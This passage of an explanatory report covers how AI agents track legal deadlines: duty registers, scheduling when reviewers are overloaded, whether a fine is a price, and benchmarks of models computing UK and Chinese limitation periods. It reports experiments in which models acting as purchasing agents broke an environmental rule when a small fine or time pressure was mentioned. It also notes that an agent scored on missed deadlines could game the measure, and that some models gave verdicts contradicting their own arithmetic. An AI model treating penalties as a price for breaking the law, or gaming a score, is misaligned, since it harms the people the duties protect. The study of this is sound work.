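Suppose the agent treats the woman's Friday message, which names an account with 150 pictures, as incomplete and counts the deadline from the message with the link instead.

| Time | Event | Recorded trigger | End time | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 8:15 a.m. | The woman sends the link | Saturday, 8:15 a.m. | Monday, 8:15 a.m. | Pending |
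| Monday, 7:45 a.m. | A reviewer decides that Friday's message was sufficient | Friday, 9:40 p.m. | Sunday, 9:40 p.m. | Breached but still owed |
| Monday, 7:55 a.m. | The platform removes the picture and finishes the search | Friday, 9:40 p.m. | Sunday, 9:40 p.m. | Breached |

Just before the correction, the platform appeared to have half an hour left, but the removal was already 10 hours and 5 minutes late. If the agent had kept both possible triggers and worked to the earlier deadline, the reviewer's decision would have made no difference.

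A correction can also remove a breach. If the agent had counted from Friday, the entry would have shown a breach on Sunday night. If a reviewer then decided on Monday at 7:45 a.m. that Friday's message was insufficient, they would have to move the entry back to "pending", with 30 minutes left. In the logic, a broken safety property stays broken, but only if the log is correct. The register therefore has to let people reverse a breach when they correct the facts behind it.

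When a trigger time is corrected, the software should add a new line to the register and keep the old one. Each line must show when the event happened and when someone recorded it. If the FTC asks why nobody acted on Sunday, the platform can then show that its register listed Monday as the deadline at the time, which explains the delay but may not excuse it. The software also has to recalculate everything that depends on the trigger, including the 43-hour warning.

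### Terms that a formula cannot define

A lawyer might object that these formulas leave out the difficult part. Nobody has settled what makes a request valid, so `valid_request(r)` is less precise than it looks, and `aware(b)` does not help a company decide whether its agent's report made it aware.

Attempts to formalise whole laws partly support this objection. Hublet and colleagues examined DAPRECO, an earlier translation of the GDPR into 966 formulas. One formula covered a company's duty to be able to prove that a person consented to the use of their data. Legal experts had validated it, yet it applied only if the person consented at the same moment as the company used the data. A company that used data in March on the basis of consent given in January would not have had to prove that consent. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts missed the error because nobody had documented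 what the terms meant and the notation for time was too complex. They made their own corrections without legal experts, so those may also contain mistakes.

Software doesn't need to define "valid" to track the deadline, because a person can make that decision and the program can treat it as an event. Arfelt and colleagues do this with the GDPR's requirement of a legal basis for using data. Their program checks whether the organisation has *claimed* a basis, and people judge whether the claim is good.

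They tried the method on a Danish foundation's log of 12,151 events from 587 grant applications. They first had to decide what each type of log entry meant in law, for example that withdrawing an application counts as a request to delete it. The program then found eight withdrawn applications that the foundation had never deleted, along with nine other violations. The foundation had not broken the GDPR, because the log predates it. The test still shows that a program can find missed deadlines once people have settled the legal meaning of the events.

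Arfelt and colleagues did not formalise the duty to report data breaches because they classed it as a rule about the organisation rather than its systems. They also noted that such actions do not happen at scale. This reasoning is weaker for a company whose agents detect breaches and send the notices, because both the detection and the notice then appear in a log.

Leaving decisions to people creates a new risk. If nobody ever decides whether a request is valid, `valid_request(r)` never becomes true and the takedown formula is never broken. A platform could have a perfect record by ignoring its inbox. The decision therefore needs a deadline of its own, which the platform can set, where *m* is any message that might be a request:

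`G( received(m) → F≤4h decided(m) )`

Until the reviewer decides whether a message is valid, the agent should assume that it is and count the time from its arrival. If the reviewer finds the message valid, the register must date the trigger from that arrival, not from the decision. Otherwise four hours of review would turn the woman's 48 hours into 52.

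## Deciding which duty comes first when time runs short

A rule that somebody must decide within four hours whether a request is valid works only if a reviewer is free in that time. Software rarely causes the delay, because an agent can read a request, find the post and prepare the removal in a minute or two. A company that needs more agents can start them, but adding people is harder. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, accept that an agent should sometimes consult a lawyer, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make it far less efficient. Other steps depend on outsiders, such as an authority that has to correct a defective order, and faster computers don't speed up their replies.

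Delays grow sharply once reviewers are almost fully occupied. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built from records of its moderation queues. In one run, moving an extra queue to a review centre in Texas raised the centre's workload by only 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. But the average time from a report's arrival to a decision rose sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Reviewers use spare hours to catch up after a burst of reports, and those hours had fallen from 59 to 7. These are simulated averages, and reports that arrive during a burst wait much longer.

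### Three duties and one reviewer

A platform with one reviewer on duty might face three deadlines at once. It has two of three hours left to comply with an official Indian order, four of 72 hours left to notify an EU authority after becoming aware of a data breach, and five of 48 hours left to act on a US request to remove an intimate image.

| Duty | Due in | Work needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
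| Indian order | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| GDPR notice | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| US removal | 5 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |

Together, the duties need 6.5 hours of work in the next five hours. A dashboard that checked them one by one would miss the problem, because each duty has slack when considered alone.

### Earliest deadline first

The obvious rule is to work on whatever is due soonest and switch if something due sooner arrives. In *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, Liu and Layland (1973) compared this rule, called earliest deadline first, with fixed priorities, which rank each task permanently. On a single processor, earliest deadline first can guarantee that every deadline is met even when the tasks need all of the processor's time. With many tasks, even the best fixed ranking may guarantee this only while they need no more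 than about 70% of it.

A fixed ranking, such as always handling takedowns before breach notices, can make a platform miss a deadline it could have met. If each task takes two hours, and the takedown is due tomorrow but the notice is due in three hours, doing the takedown first makes the notice an hour late.

Michael Dertouzos proved in 1974 that if any order of work on one processor meets every deadline, earliest deadline first does too, even when tasks arrive without warning. The proof starts with a reviewer's schedule that meets every deadline. If the reviewer works on a less urgent duty while a more urgent one waits, that piece of work can be swapped with a later piece of the urgent duty. The urgent duty then finishes no later than before. The other piece moves into a slot that ends before the urgent deadline, so it still meets its own, later deadline. Repeating the swap eventually produces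 earliest deadline first without making any duty late.

The proof assumes one worker who can drop a task and resume it without losing any work. A reviewer interrupted by an Indian order halfway through a breach report will lose some. With two reviewers, earliest deadline first can miss a deadline even when all the tasks could be finished on time. Suppose two one-hour reviews are due in two hours and a three-hour report is due in three. To finish everything on time, one reviewer has to start the report at once while the other does both short reviews. Earliest deadline first assigns both reviewers to the short reviews, so the report finishes an hour late.

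The rule also fails when there is too much work. In the three-duty queue, the reviewer finishes the Indian order at hour 1.5. The GDPR notice needs three hours and is due in 2.5, so it will be late even if the reviewer starts it immediately. The rule still puts it next. The reviewer sends it at hour 4.5 and finishes the US removal at hour 6.5, so the removal is late too, although it could have been on time if it had gone first. *Competitive On-Line Scheduling* describes the rule as completing everything when there is enough capacity but performing poorly under overload.

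Handling the earliest deadline first keeps the longest delay as short as possible when all the work is already in the queue. Here, nothing is more than 1.5 hours late.

### Moore's algorithm for the fewest late tasks

*An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm* (Moore, 1968) addresses a different problem, how to make as few tasks late as possible. In T. J. Hodgson's simpler version of the algorithm, the scheduler lists the tasks by deadline and adds them to a plan one at a time. Whenever the work in the plan runs past the deadline of the task just added, the scheduler drops the longest task in the plan. It does the dropped tasks at the end.

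For the three-duty queue, the steps are:

1. Add the Indian order. The plan takes 1.5 hours and the deadline is hour 2, so the order stays.
2. Add the GDPR notice. The plan takes 4.5 hours and the deadline is hour 4, so the longest task, the notice, drops out.
3. Add the US removal. The plan takes 3.5 hours and the deadline is hour 5, so the removal stays.

Only the notice is late, at hour 6.5. *A Simple Optimality Proof of Moore's Sequencing Algorithm* shows by induction that no order can make fewer tasks late. At every step, the plan holds as many on-time tasks as possible and, among plans with that many, takes the least total time. When a new task doesn't fit, dropping the longest task leaves the most room for the next. Cai and Li (2015) examine this least-time property in *Minimum Total Processing Time Analysis for Moore-Algorithm*. A scheduler can skip the full procedure if earliest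 deadline first makes no more than one task late, because, as *Due Dates* points out, that order is then already optimal by this measure.

The algorithm counts a takedown one minute late the same as a breach notice one week late. It also tends to miss the deadlines for long tasks, which in legal work are often the difficult ones. An agent rewarded for missing few deadlines could leave the most serious breach until last and still score well. If new tasks keep arriving, it might never reach that breach.

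The method also requires knowing how long each task will take. *Scheduling to Minimize the Number of Late Jobs* adapts it to uncertain times by accepting a task only if its chance of finishing on time exceeds a chosen level. Suppose one US removal in five takes four hours instead of two. If the reviewer starts a removal at hour 1.5, it has an 80% chance of meeting its deadline. A platform that requires 90% should therefore call for help, even though the removal would be on time if it took two hours.

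### A shorter first notice

Under both rules, the amount of work is fixed, but the law sometimes lets a company do part of it later. If a brief first GDPR notice takes half an hour, the reviewer can finish the Indian order at hour 1.5, send the first notice at hour 2 and finish the US removal at hour 4. The reviewer then spends 2.5 hours on the rest of the notice, and every deadline is met.

The GDPR lets a company provide information in phases "where, and in so far as, it is not possible" to provide everything at once. A company that is still investigating can easily meet that condition. A company that has all the facts but no free reviewer has a weaker case, because a regulator could answer that a staff shortage doesn't make full notice impossible. That company should probably still send the short notice, since a complete one at hour 6.5 would certainly be late. The other two duties are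 harder to split into phases.

### Work that arrives without warning

A fourth duty could arrive at any moment and spoil the plan. A scheduler is "online" if it learns of each task only when the task arrives. *Value vs Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions* explains that computer scientists evaluate an online scheduler by comparing the value it secures with what an imaginary scheduler that knew the future would secure. In this measure, a task's value equals the time it takes to run if it finishes by its deadline, and is zero otherwise.

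In 1991 Baruah, Koren and colleagues proved in *On the competitiveness of on-line real-time task scheduling* that no online scheduler can guarantee more than a quarter of the value achievable with advance knowledge of every task. The proof uses a sequence of tasks with no slack, in which each new task arrives just before the current one finishes and is worth more. Suppose a three-hour task arrives just before a one-hour task is done. Finishing the first task secures one hour of value. A scheduler with advance knowledge gets almost four, because it fills the first hour with a stream of tiny tasks and then does the three-hour one. If the online scheduler switches to the three-hour task, an eight-hour task arrives just before that one is done, and finishing the current task now secures 3 hours of value out of a possible 12. At the next step, it secures 8 out of 32. The full proof uses slightly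 smaller steps so that the sequence must end, and constant switching doesn't help.

An algorithm called D-over achieves this one-quarter guarantee and still completes everything when there is enough capacity, according to *Competitive On-Line Scheduling*. But the best possible guarantee is lower if some hours of work are worth more than others. When the most valuable hour is worth *k* times the least valuable, it is 1/(1 + √*k*)², so a ninefold difference reduces it from a quarter to a sixteenth.

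These are worst cases, and most real queues are easier to schedule. In *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems*, Baruah and Haritsa point out that the bound of a quarter assumes deadlines can be arbitrarily tight, and they give an algorithm that does better when tightness is limited. A US removal that needs two hours has a window 24 times as long as the work, while the Indian order's window is only twice as long as the work, so an overloaded platform has far less room to recover in India. An attacker could also create something close to the worst case by flooding a platform with false requests.

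Baruah, Koren and colleagues note in *On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload* that finding the most valuable set of tasks to complete is NP-hard, even when every task is known in advance. No known method is fast for every large queue. This hardly matters for a small legal team, because with 12 duties a program can try all 4,096 possible sets and check whether each can be finished on time by doing the duty with the earliest deadline first.

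### Ranking the same queue by fine and by harm

The program still needs a value for completing each duty, and that value changes with time. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, Jensen, Locke and Tokuda published the central paper on this idea in 1985. They gave each task a function that specifies the value of finishing it at any given moment. An ordinary deadline is a special case of such a function. The value of removing an intimate image falls from the first minute, drops again at hour 48, when a penalty becomes possible, and remains well above zero afterwards. A GDPR notice loses little value before hour 72.

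One way to set these values is by the maximum fine. The GDPR notice then comes first because its maximum is in the millions of euros. The US removal follows at $53,088, and the Indian order comes last because it has no fixed fine. The reviewer sends the notice at hour 3, removes the image at hour 5, exactly on the deadline, and complies with the Indian order 4.5 hours late.

Maximum fines are a poor guide to what a company would pay. It may pay nothing under the GDPR for a short delay with a good explanation, while losing immunity in India could expose it to a serious claim over a single post.

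If the agent ranks duties by harm to the people affected, the image comes first, because more people may save it every hour. The breach notice probably comes next, although notifying the authority helps the people whose data leaked only indirectly. If the breach puts them at high risk, the company has a separate duty to tell them, which may be more urgent for them than the notice. The agent can't rank the Indian order without reading it, since it might concern a threat against someone, or it might concern a joke about a minister, in which case it goes last.

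| Order of work | Indian order done (due at 2) | GDPR notice sent (due at 4) | Image removed (due at 5) | Late duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Moore's algorithm | 1.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Largest maximum fine first | 6.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Greatest harm first | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Short first GDPR notice | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Ranking by harm misses two deadlines but removes the image at hour 2, earlier than any other order in the table. The order that misses no deadline leaves it up twice as long. Most of this difference disappears if the agent hides the image at once, and the platform can then follow the last row without making the woman wait.

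### How moderation queues set priorities

Facebook's simulator ranks reports mostly by expected harm. Its measure of a review's value can combine the severity of the content, its predicted views and the time a review takes. In one formula for reports that need a quick decision, the priority at time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>escalate</sub> + *α* · commit(*t*).

The first term is the predicted chance that the report will need escalation, and the second grows as the report waits. When Makhijani and colleagues increased *α*, fewer reports exceeded the company's time limit, but escalated reports took longer.

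A platform that adapts the formula to a queue that mixes several laws should replace waiting time with slack, because the laws set different deadlines. After two hours, an Indian order has one hour left and a US request has 46. Predicted views are also a poor guide to some legal duties. An intimate image that only 40 classmates can see would rank low, but it could severely harm the person shown, and it has the same 48-hour limit as an image with a million views.

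Makhijani and colleagues also warn that a strict ranking of queues can leave the lower ones neglected, because reviewers who can work on several keep choosing the top one. They tested reserving 40% of assignments for a middle-ranked group of queues, which achieved less total value than the strict ranking when there were few reviewers but more when there were more reviewers. For legal duties, reserving a small share for lower-ranked queues makes sense even when reviewers are scarce, because otherwise a steady supply of urgent takedowns could delay an overdue breach notice for weeks.

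### Is a fine a price?

An agent that decides which duty to do late by comparing fines could also compare a fine with a reviewer's wages and decide not to do the duty at all. If a platform believes that the FTC pursues one late removal in a thousand, the expected penalty is about $53, which may be less than the cost of two hours of review. In that case, an agent that minimised expected cost would let the deadline pass even if a reviewer was available.

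*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which is a payment for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something it forbids. According to the economics site Living Economics, a sanction makes the cost jump at the forbidden line, whereas a price does not. The site adds that some people treat sanctions as prices anyway and discount the penalty by the chance of being caught.

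O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that an agent should obey the law even when disobedience would cost its owner less. They compare an agent that obeys only when obedience is cheaper to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about law only for its consequences. They prefer an agent that acts as if the law imposes obligations, an attitude that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view. They also draw on agency law, under which a human agent must obey only lawful instructions. By analogy, the software should refuse a manager's instruction to let deadlines lapse when the penalties are small.

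Treating fines as prices makes the most sense when compliance costs vary greatly between companies and the fine reflects the harm. Companies that can comply cheaply then do so, and the others pay for the damage they cause. The takedown penalty doesn't work like this. Its maximum is the same for an image that three people saw and one that spread widely, a company pays only if the FTC brings a case, and the civil penalty goes to the government instead of the woman.

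A better argument against strict compliance is that legislators write many rules expecting people to break them sometimes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report the concern that automation could cause rarely enforced rules to be applied more strictly than anyone intended. One answer is to limit which laws an agent must follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post, proposes only "some defined set" of rules, and the 2025 article accepts that an agent should probably sometimes be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful. That article mainly addresses high-stakes work, especially in government, rather than cases like late takedowns. Timed duties also often include flexible wording, such as "where feasible" in the GDPR. An agent can rely on that wording openly without treating a fine as the price of missing a deadline.

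Another objection, which some workshop participants shared, is that liability already gives companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted this because insurers will often bear the cost, and insurance appears to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity. Even if liability works, it encourages a company to limit its total losses, which could mean paying for some breaches of duty it could have avoided.

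Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can durably build legal compliance into an agent. Experiments give this doubt some support. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule covered the purchase, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others and delivered several days later. Compliance fell in half the models when a neutral statement of the rule also mentioned a $2,400 fine and a low chance of an audit. Kimi K2.5 dropped from 93% to 40% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 60% to 8%. Gemini 3 Flash always complied with a firmly worded version that mentioned no fine, but only 34% of the time once the prompt added the small fine.

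Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) study of daycare centres. When the centres introduced a fine for collecting children late, lateness increased because parents saw the fine as the price of extra time.

Compliance was worse under time pressure. When an employee told the assistant that the purchase was urgent, and the prompt combined the neutral rule with the small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less. An instruction to follow all laws regardless of the request fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The study ran each condition 25 times, so individual percentages are imprecise. It also left out the strongest models now available and tested a purchasing rule rather than a legal deadline. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a similar problem with the GDPR and the EU AI Act in simulated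 business tasks.

These results are a good reason to keep fines out of the prompt. The duty register can store the penalty, and ordinary scheduling code can use it if two duties collide. The prompt should state the duty as a command. Hiding the fine doesn't settle the argument about prices, but the two sides can still agree about the three-duty queue. If no order of work can meet every deadline, a company can compare the consequences of lateness without buying permission to break the law. It would be buying permission only if a reviewer were available and it decided that using them would cost too much.

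### Duties that contradict each other

Some conflicts would remain even with unlimited staff. A court might order a news site to publish a correction about a candidate at 9 a.m. on Monday, during an election silence that forbids it. The site would breach the order if it waited until Tuesday.

The agent should first check whether one action can satisfy both duties. If one country orders the removal of a post and another requires the platform to keep it available, blocking it in the first country may be enough. If one law requires deletion from public view and another requires preservation as evidence, the platform can move the file to restricted storage. No single action can satisfy both duties for the correction, so a lawyer has to ask the court for a different time before Monday. The agent should not simply obey the more recent instruction or the one with the larger fine, because it has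 no authority to decide which law prevails.

### What to do when no order meets every deadline

An agent can detect an overload before anything is late. For each deadline, it adds up all the work due by then and compares the total with the time available. In the three-duty queue, 4.5 hours of work are due by hour 4, so the agent can calculate at hour 0 that one reviewer can't fully complete all of it in time.

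The agent should immediately tell both the duty lawyer and whoever can assign more staff. All three deadlines could be met if a second reviewer took the GDPR notice and started by hour 1. A message at hour 3.5, when the notice is nearly due, would be too late to help. The agent's message should list the duties, the shortfall in hours, the options, and what will happen if nobody replies.

Meanwhile, the reviewer can start on the Indian order, which comes first under earliest deadline first, under Moore's algorithm and in the plan with a short notice. The lawyer then has until hour 1.5 to approve the short notice. If the short notice isn't available and no help arrives, Moore's order is the best default for this queue. It makes one duty late instead of two, removes the image 1.5 hours sooner than the ranking by fine, and delays the duty whose law provides for late performance with reasons.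 People should choose such defaults in advance and put them in code, because the purchasing experiment suggests that a model under time pressure chooses poorly when deciding which rule to break.

Whether it helps to warn somebody outside the company depends on the duty:

| Duty | Whom to tell | Effect of telling them before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR notice | The data protection authority | A partial notice can meet the deadline if phased reporting is lawful |
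| US image removal | The person who made the request | No extension, but she learns where the request stands |
| Indian order | The court or official who issued it | No extension under the rules |
| EU terrorist content order | The authority that issued it | The hour starts later if compliance is genuinely impossible for now |
| US federal court filing | The court | It may extend many deadlines for "good cause"; after the deadline, it also requires "excusable neglect" |

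A lawyer should approve any message that admits a coming breach, since a regulator may later use it as evidence. The agent can draft the message and, if the company has authorised it in advance, send a routine first notice or a status update by itself.

Okamoto and colleagues recommend sending rushed requests to human reviewers. This is sensible, but those requests join a queue that is already too long, so a platform has to keep some reviewer time free for them. It also has to use quiet periods well. The reviewer in the example could have met all three deadlines in full if they had spent an hour and a half on the breach notice at any point in the previous 68 hours.

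## Tests of whether language models can work out a legal deadline

Every method of ranking a queue starts from a list of deadlines, and a wrong deadline spoils the ranking. A language model can read the documents and state the deadline itself, or it can extract the relevant facts and leave the calculation to ordinary code. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) compared the two methods on claims that British employees had brought against their employers.

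### Three months less a day, and a pause for conciliation

For years, employees in Britain had to claim unfair dismissal within "three months beginning with the effective date of termination". This rule is known as "three months less a day" because the day of termination counts as the first day. Someone dismissed on February 17, for example, had until May 16.

Before claiming, the employee normally has to contact Acas, the public conciliation service, which tries to settle the dispute. Section 207B of the Employment Rights Act 1996, *Extension of time limits to facilitate conciliation before institution of proceedings* (2020), excludes from the time limit the days after first contact (Day A), up to and including the day the employee receives Acas's certificate (Day B). If the limit would expire between Day A and one month after Day B, it expires at the end of that month instead. *In sequence*,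 a case note from the British law firm Thompsons, explains that the two rules apply one after the other.

In one real case, an employer dismissed someone on March 20, 2015. The employee contacted Acas on June 18 and received the certificate on June 30. The initial limit of three months less a day ended on June 19. The 12 paused days moved it to July 1, which was less than a month after the certificate, so the second rule moved it to July 30. The employee filed on July 31, a day late.

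The pause can be harder to apply than this. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *C Raison v DF Capital Bank Ltd & Ors* (2025), a bank executive contacted Acas on February 13, 2023, lost her job on February 17 and received the certificate on February 28. She filed on May 30. If all 15 days of the pause counted, her limit was May 31 and she was in time. Lower tribunals had disagreed about whether to count the days before dismissal. The appeal tribunal held that a time limit can't be paused before it starts, so only the 11 days after her dismissal counted. That made her limit May 27, and she was three days late. A programmer who read the section literally might get a third answer, May 28, because the day of dismissal falls within both the three months and the pause.

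The executive had taken a solicitor's advice on the time limit, but this didn't save her claim. The first tribunal reasoned that, because previous decisions conflicted, the only reasonable course was to file by the earlier date.

The basic period was also due to become six months for dismissals on or after October 1, 2026, according to Thompsons' *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*. Earlier events keep the old limit, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Without a pause for conciliation, an employee dismissed on September 30 would have until December 29, and one dismissed a day later would have until March 31, 2027. Conciliation can now last up to 12 weeks, so the final date may stay unknown for a long time.

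### Seven rulings on whether a claim was late

Zhyrko and colleagues used six Employment Appeal Tribunal judgments from 2025 and 2026, all issued after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They examined one judgment under two statutes and counted it as two rulings, for a total of seven.

In the split method, a model turns the judgment into a graph of dated facts, with links that record how one date depends on another. Code then finds the fact that matches the statute's trigger, adds the period and any pause, and returns the deadline with its working. If no fact matches, or several matching facts conflict, the code abstains and reports why. The same process extracts the period and trigger from the statute, but a person confirms the counting rule once for each statute.

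The researchers first gave the code facts that people had checked. Its results matched the tribunal's decisions in six of the seven rulings, and matched to the day the two deadlines and one boundary date that judges had stated. In the seventh, the tribunal found the claim in time but its judgment did not give the conciliation dates, and the code reported that they were missing.

Four models answered directly from the judgment, the statute and the conciliation rule. The researchers had removed every sentence that revealed the deadline or the outcome.

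| System | Correct verdicts | Exact deadlines | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:e4b | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |
| Code with checked facts | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | Not given |

The last row mainly shows that the code applies the rule correctly. It is not a fair comparison, because the models had to find the facts themselves.

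GPT-5.4 subtracted the day in all seven responses, but in two of them its verdict contradicted its calculation. Across the three GPT models, this happened in six of 21 responses. Each time, the claim was late according to the calculation, but the model called it in time. An employee who relied on such a verdict before filing could lose the right to sue. The answer format may partly explain the contradictions, since the verdict came before the arithmetic, and a model could have given one answer and then calculated another.

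The verdict scores deserve less weight than the exact dates. Only one of the real claims was in time, so a program that always answered "late" would also have got six of seven right. For the same reason, a model that calculated correctly had only one chance to misreport an in-time claim as late, so the six contradictions don't show that models lean towards calling claims timely.

When GPT-5.4 received six related questions about each ruling in separate calls, its answers contradicted each other in four of seven rulings, although it got five verdicts right. When it received all the questions in one prompt, the contradictions disappeared, but it got only four verdicts right. Consistent answers are therefore not a reliable sign that the deadline is correct.

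The researchers also ran the whole split method without human help, using gemma4:e4b and GPT-5.4-mini to extract the facts from redacted and full texts. In 28 attempts, the code gave 14 verdicts and abstained on the rest. Twelve of the 14 verdicts were right, but only nine had the correct number of days. One verdict was right even though the model had picked a trigger date 206 days too early and mistaken an internal grievance for the tribunal claim.

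### 427 altered judgments

Seven rulings are too few to estimate an error rate, so Zhyrko and colleagues made more cases from them. For each ruling, they moved the triggering date one day at a time through the 61 days around the point where the claim becomes late, and shifted earlier dates in the story with it to keep the text consistent. This produced 427 cases, about half of them in time. They tested only two small models on these cases, gemma4:e4b and llama3.1:8b.

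| Measure | gemma4:e4b, split | gemma4:e4b, direct | llama3.1:8b, split | llama3.1:8b, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 67% | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Correct, where both methods answered | 90.2% | 61.2% | 82.2% | 54.6% |
| Correct over all cases, with abstentions as errors | 60.4% | 64.6% | 33.5% | 60.2% |

Whether an abstention should count as an error depends on whether someone can review the case afterwards. With gemma4:e4b, the split method gave 258 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and abstained 141 times. Direct answering gave 276 right answers and 151 wrong ones. The split method is better for a company with a lawyer who can settle the 141 open cases, because it leaves far fewer unnoticed errors. If nobody can review those cases, direct answering gives slightly more right answers.

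A system could also combine the two methods by using the direct answer only when the code abstained. According to the published counts, the direct answers were right in 101 of those 141 cases, so the combined system would have got 359 of 427 right, or 84%. But it would also have made 68 errors without warning, 40 more than the split method alone.

Direct answers were erratic near the deadline. As the triggering date moves, the correct verdict changes once for each of the seven rulings. gemma4:e4b's direct verdicts changed 68 times in total, compared with 24 for the split method.

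There is less evidence for the 29-point advantage on shared cases than 427 independent cases would provide. The 61 versions of each ruling are nearly identical, so a system that misreads one tends to misread them all, and the researchers treat the sample as seven cases. The split method got 83 more of the shared cases right than direct answering did, but 80 of those came from two judgments, one of which appears under both statutes. The two methods did almost equally well on the other four judgments.

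The code under test also generated the answer key for the altered cases, so any error in how it applies the statute would appear in both its answers and the key. For example, a program that always added the whole conciliation pause would get *Raison* wrong, but this kind of test would mark it right. The comparison therefore measures whether the models found the right facts. The only evidence that the code has the law right comes from the three dates that judges gave themselves.

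### Why choosing the trigger is the bottleneck

The code's verdict was correct 98.3% of the time when gemma4:e4b extracted the right trigger, but only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance, when it extracted the wrong one. Of the 28 wrong verdicts, 24 started from the wrong trigger.

Part of the difficulty is that the statute refers to the "effective date of termination", while a judgment may just call it the dismissal. Given the full texts, GPT-5.4-mini found the right date in six of seven rulings, but the code often failed to match it to the statutory term. Of gemma4:e4b's 141 abstentions in the altered cases, 77 occurred because there was no match and 64 because the matches conflicted.

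Judgments also contain many plausible dates, such as the day of a dismissal letter and the day it arrived. One model extracted the dismissal date that the employee had argued for but the tribunal had rejected.

Choosing the date a period runs from sometimes requires a legal judgment. For a continuing act, such as a series of discriminatory incidents, the period runs from the end of the series, so somebody has to decide which incidents belong to it. In one case, all four directly tested models chose an end date 206 days away from the tribunal's. The appeal court described the tribunal's view as clearly open to it, which suggests that another view was arguable. A model with better reading comprehension would not settle that question, but a program can at least calculate the deadline from each candidate date and show a person both deadlines.

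Zhyrko and colleagues found the same weakness in 41 contracts. A language model produced ten date calculations that the code could run, and only three were correct. The lengths of the periods were almost always consistent, but in one case the model counted 21 days from the date of a letter instead of from the agreement's entry into force, as the clause required. In all three correct calculations, one sentence named both the period and the event that started it.

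This is encouraging for takedown requests, because a law that gives 48 hours from receipt states the length of the deadline and its trigger in one phrase. But if the sender completes a request later, the agent still has two possible triggers, the original request and its completion.

Abstention doesn't prevent errors that the program fails to detect. In a small pilot, a legal professional checked the tool's output on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 extracted entries were correct, but six relevant dates were missing, and the tool's own check flagged only two of them. The tool had also calculated a deadline from the date of a decision, without stating that assumption, when the legal period ran from notification.

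### Counting days and judging whether a right has expired

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks in Chinese law. In three tasks, the models must determine when a statute took effect, which version applied on a given date, and whether a given version was in force. Four concern the order and timing of events in a court case. In the last two, the models must determine whether a right has expired or a claimant has sued too late.

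The table shows three of the nine tasks. "Extended reasoning" means that the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

| Model | Days between two events | Whether a right has expired | Version of a law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 98% | 69% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, extended reasoning | 99% | 74% | 61% |
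| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 63% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extended reasoning | 98% | 64% | 58% |
| LegalOne-8B | 27% | 46% | 25% |
| LegalOne-8B, extended reasoning | 81% | 76% | 47% |

GPT-5.4's errors on expiry are unlikely to come mainly from counting. To decide whether a buyer can still cancel a contract, for example, the model has to recall the cancellation period, because the prompt doesn't include the statute. It then has to find the event that started the period and judge whether the facts are complete enough to answer. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer, so we can't tell from the gap which of these steps failed.

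The day-counting task involved choosing the correct or closest of four options, which is easier than producing an exact date. A 98% score therefore does not prove that GPT-5.4 would write the right deadline into a duty register. The expiry task allowed "yes", "no" and "cannot determine", and the last option covers disputed facts as well as missing ones.

Not every model shows the gap. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash did worse at counting days than at judging expiry. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal material, scored higher on expiry than GPT-5.4 when both used extended reasoning. There were only 180 expiry cases, so small differences are weak evidence. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 18 more cases right and Gemini 3 Flash got five fewer.

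The task on late lawsuits adds pauses and restarts to the deadline calculation. Under Chinese law, a creditor who demands payment can restart the limitation period, so a model that finds the original due date but misses a later demand will get the wrong answer. The task had only 109 cases, on which GPT-5.4 achieved an F1 score of 61 out of 100, or 70 with extended reasoning. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections.

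Extended reasoning can also use up a model's output limit before it answers, as happened to Qwen3.5-9B on 41 of the 180 expiry questions. The model scored 57% on all the questions and 74% on those it answered. Legal experts helped Li and colleagues write a shorter procedure: identify the right and the dates, find the period, locate its start, and compare. With these steps in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B performed about as well as with extended reasoning, and its responses on expiry were 70% shorter. An agent's software should treat an unfinished answer as an abstention and pass the case on.

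The weak scores on versions matter for a time limit like Britain's, which depends on whether the dismissal fell before or after October 1. In about 85% of their errors on this task, the models named the right law but the wrong version. A system can fetch the version from an official database instead of relying on the model's memory.

### Dates that don't exist

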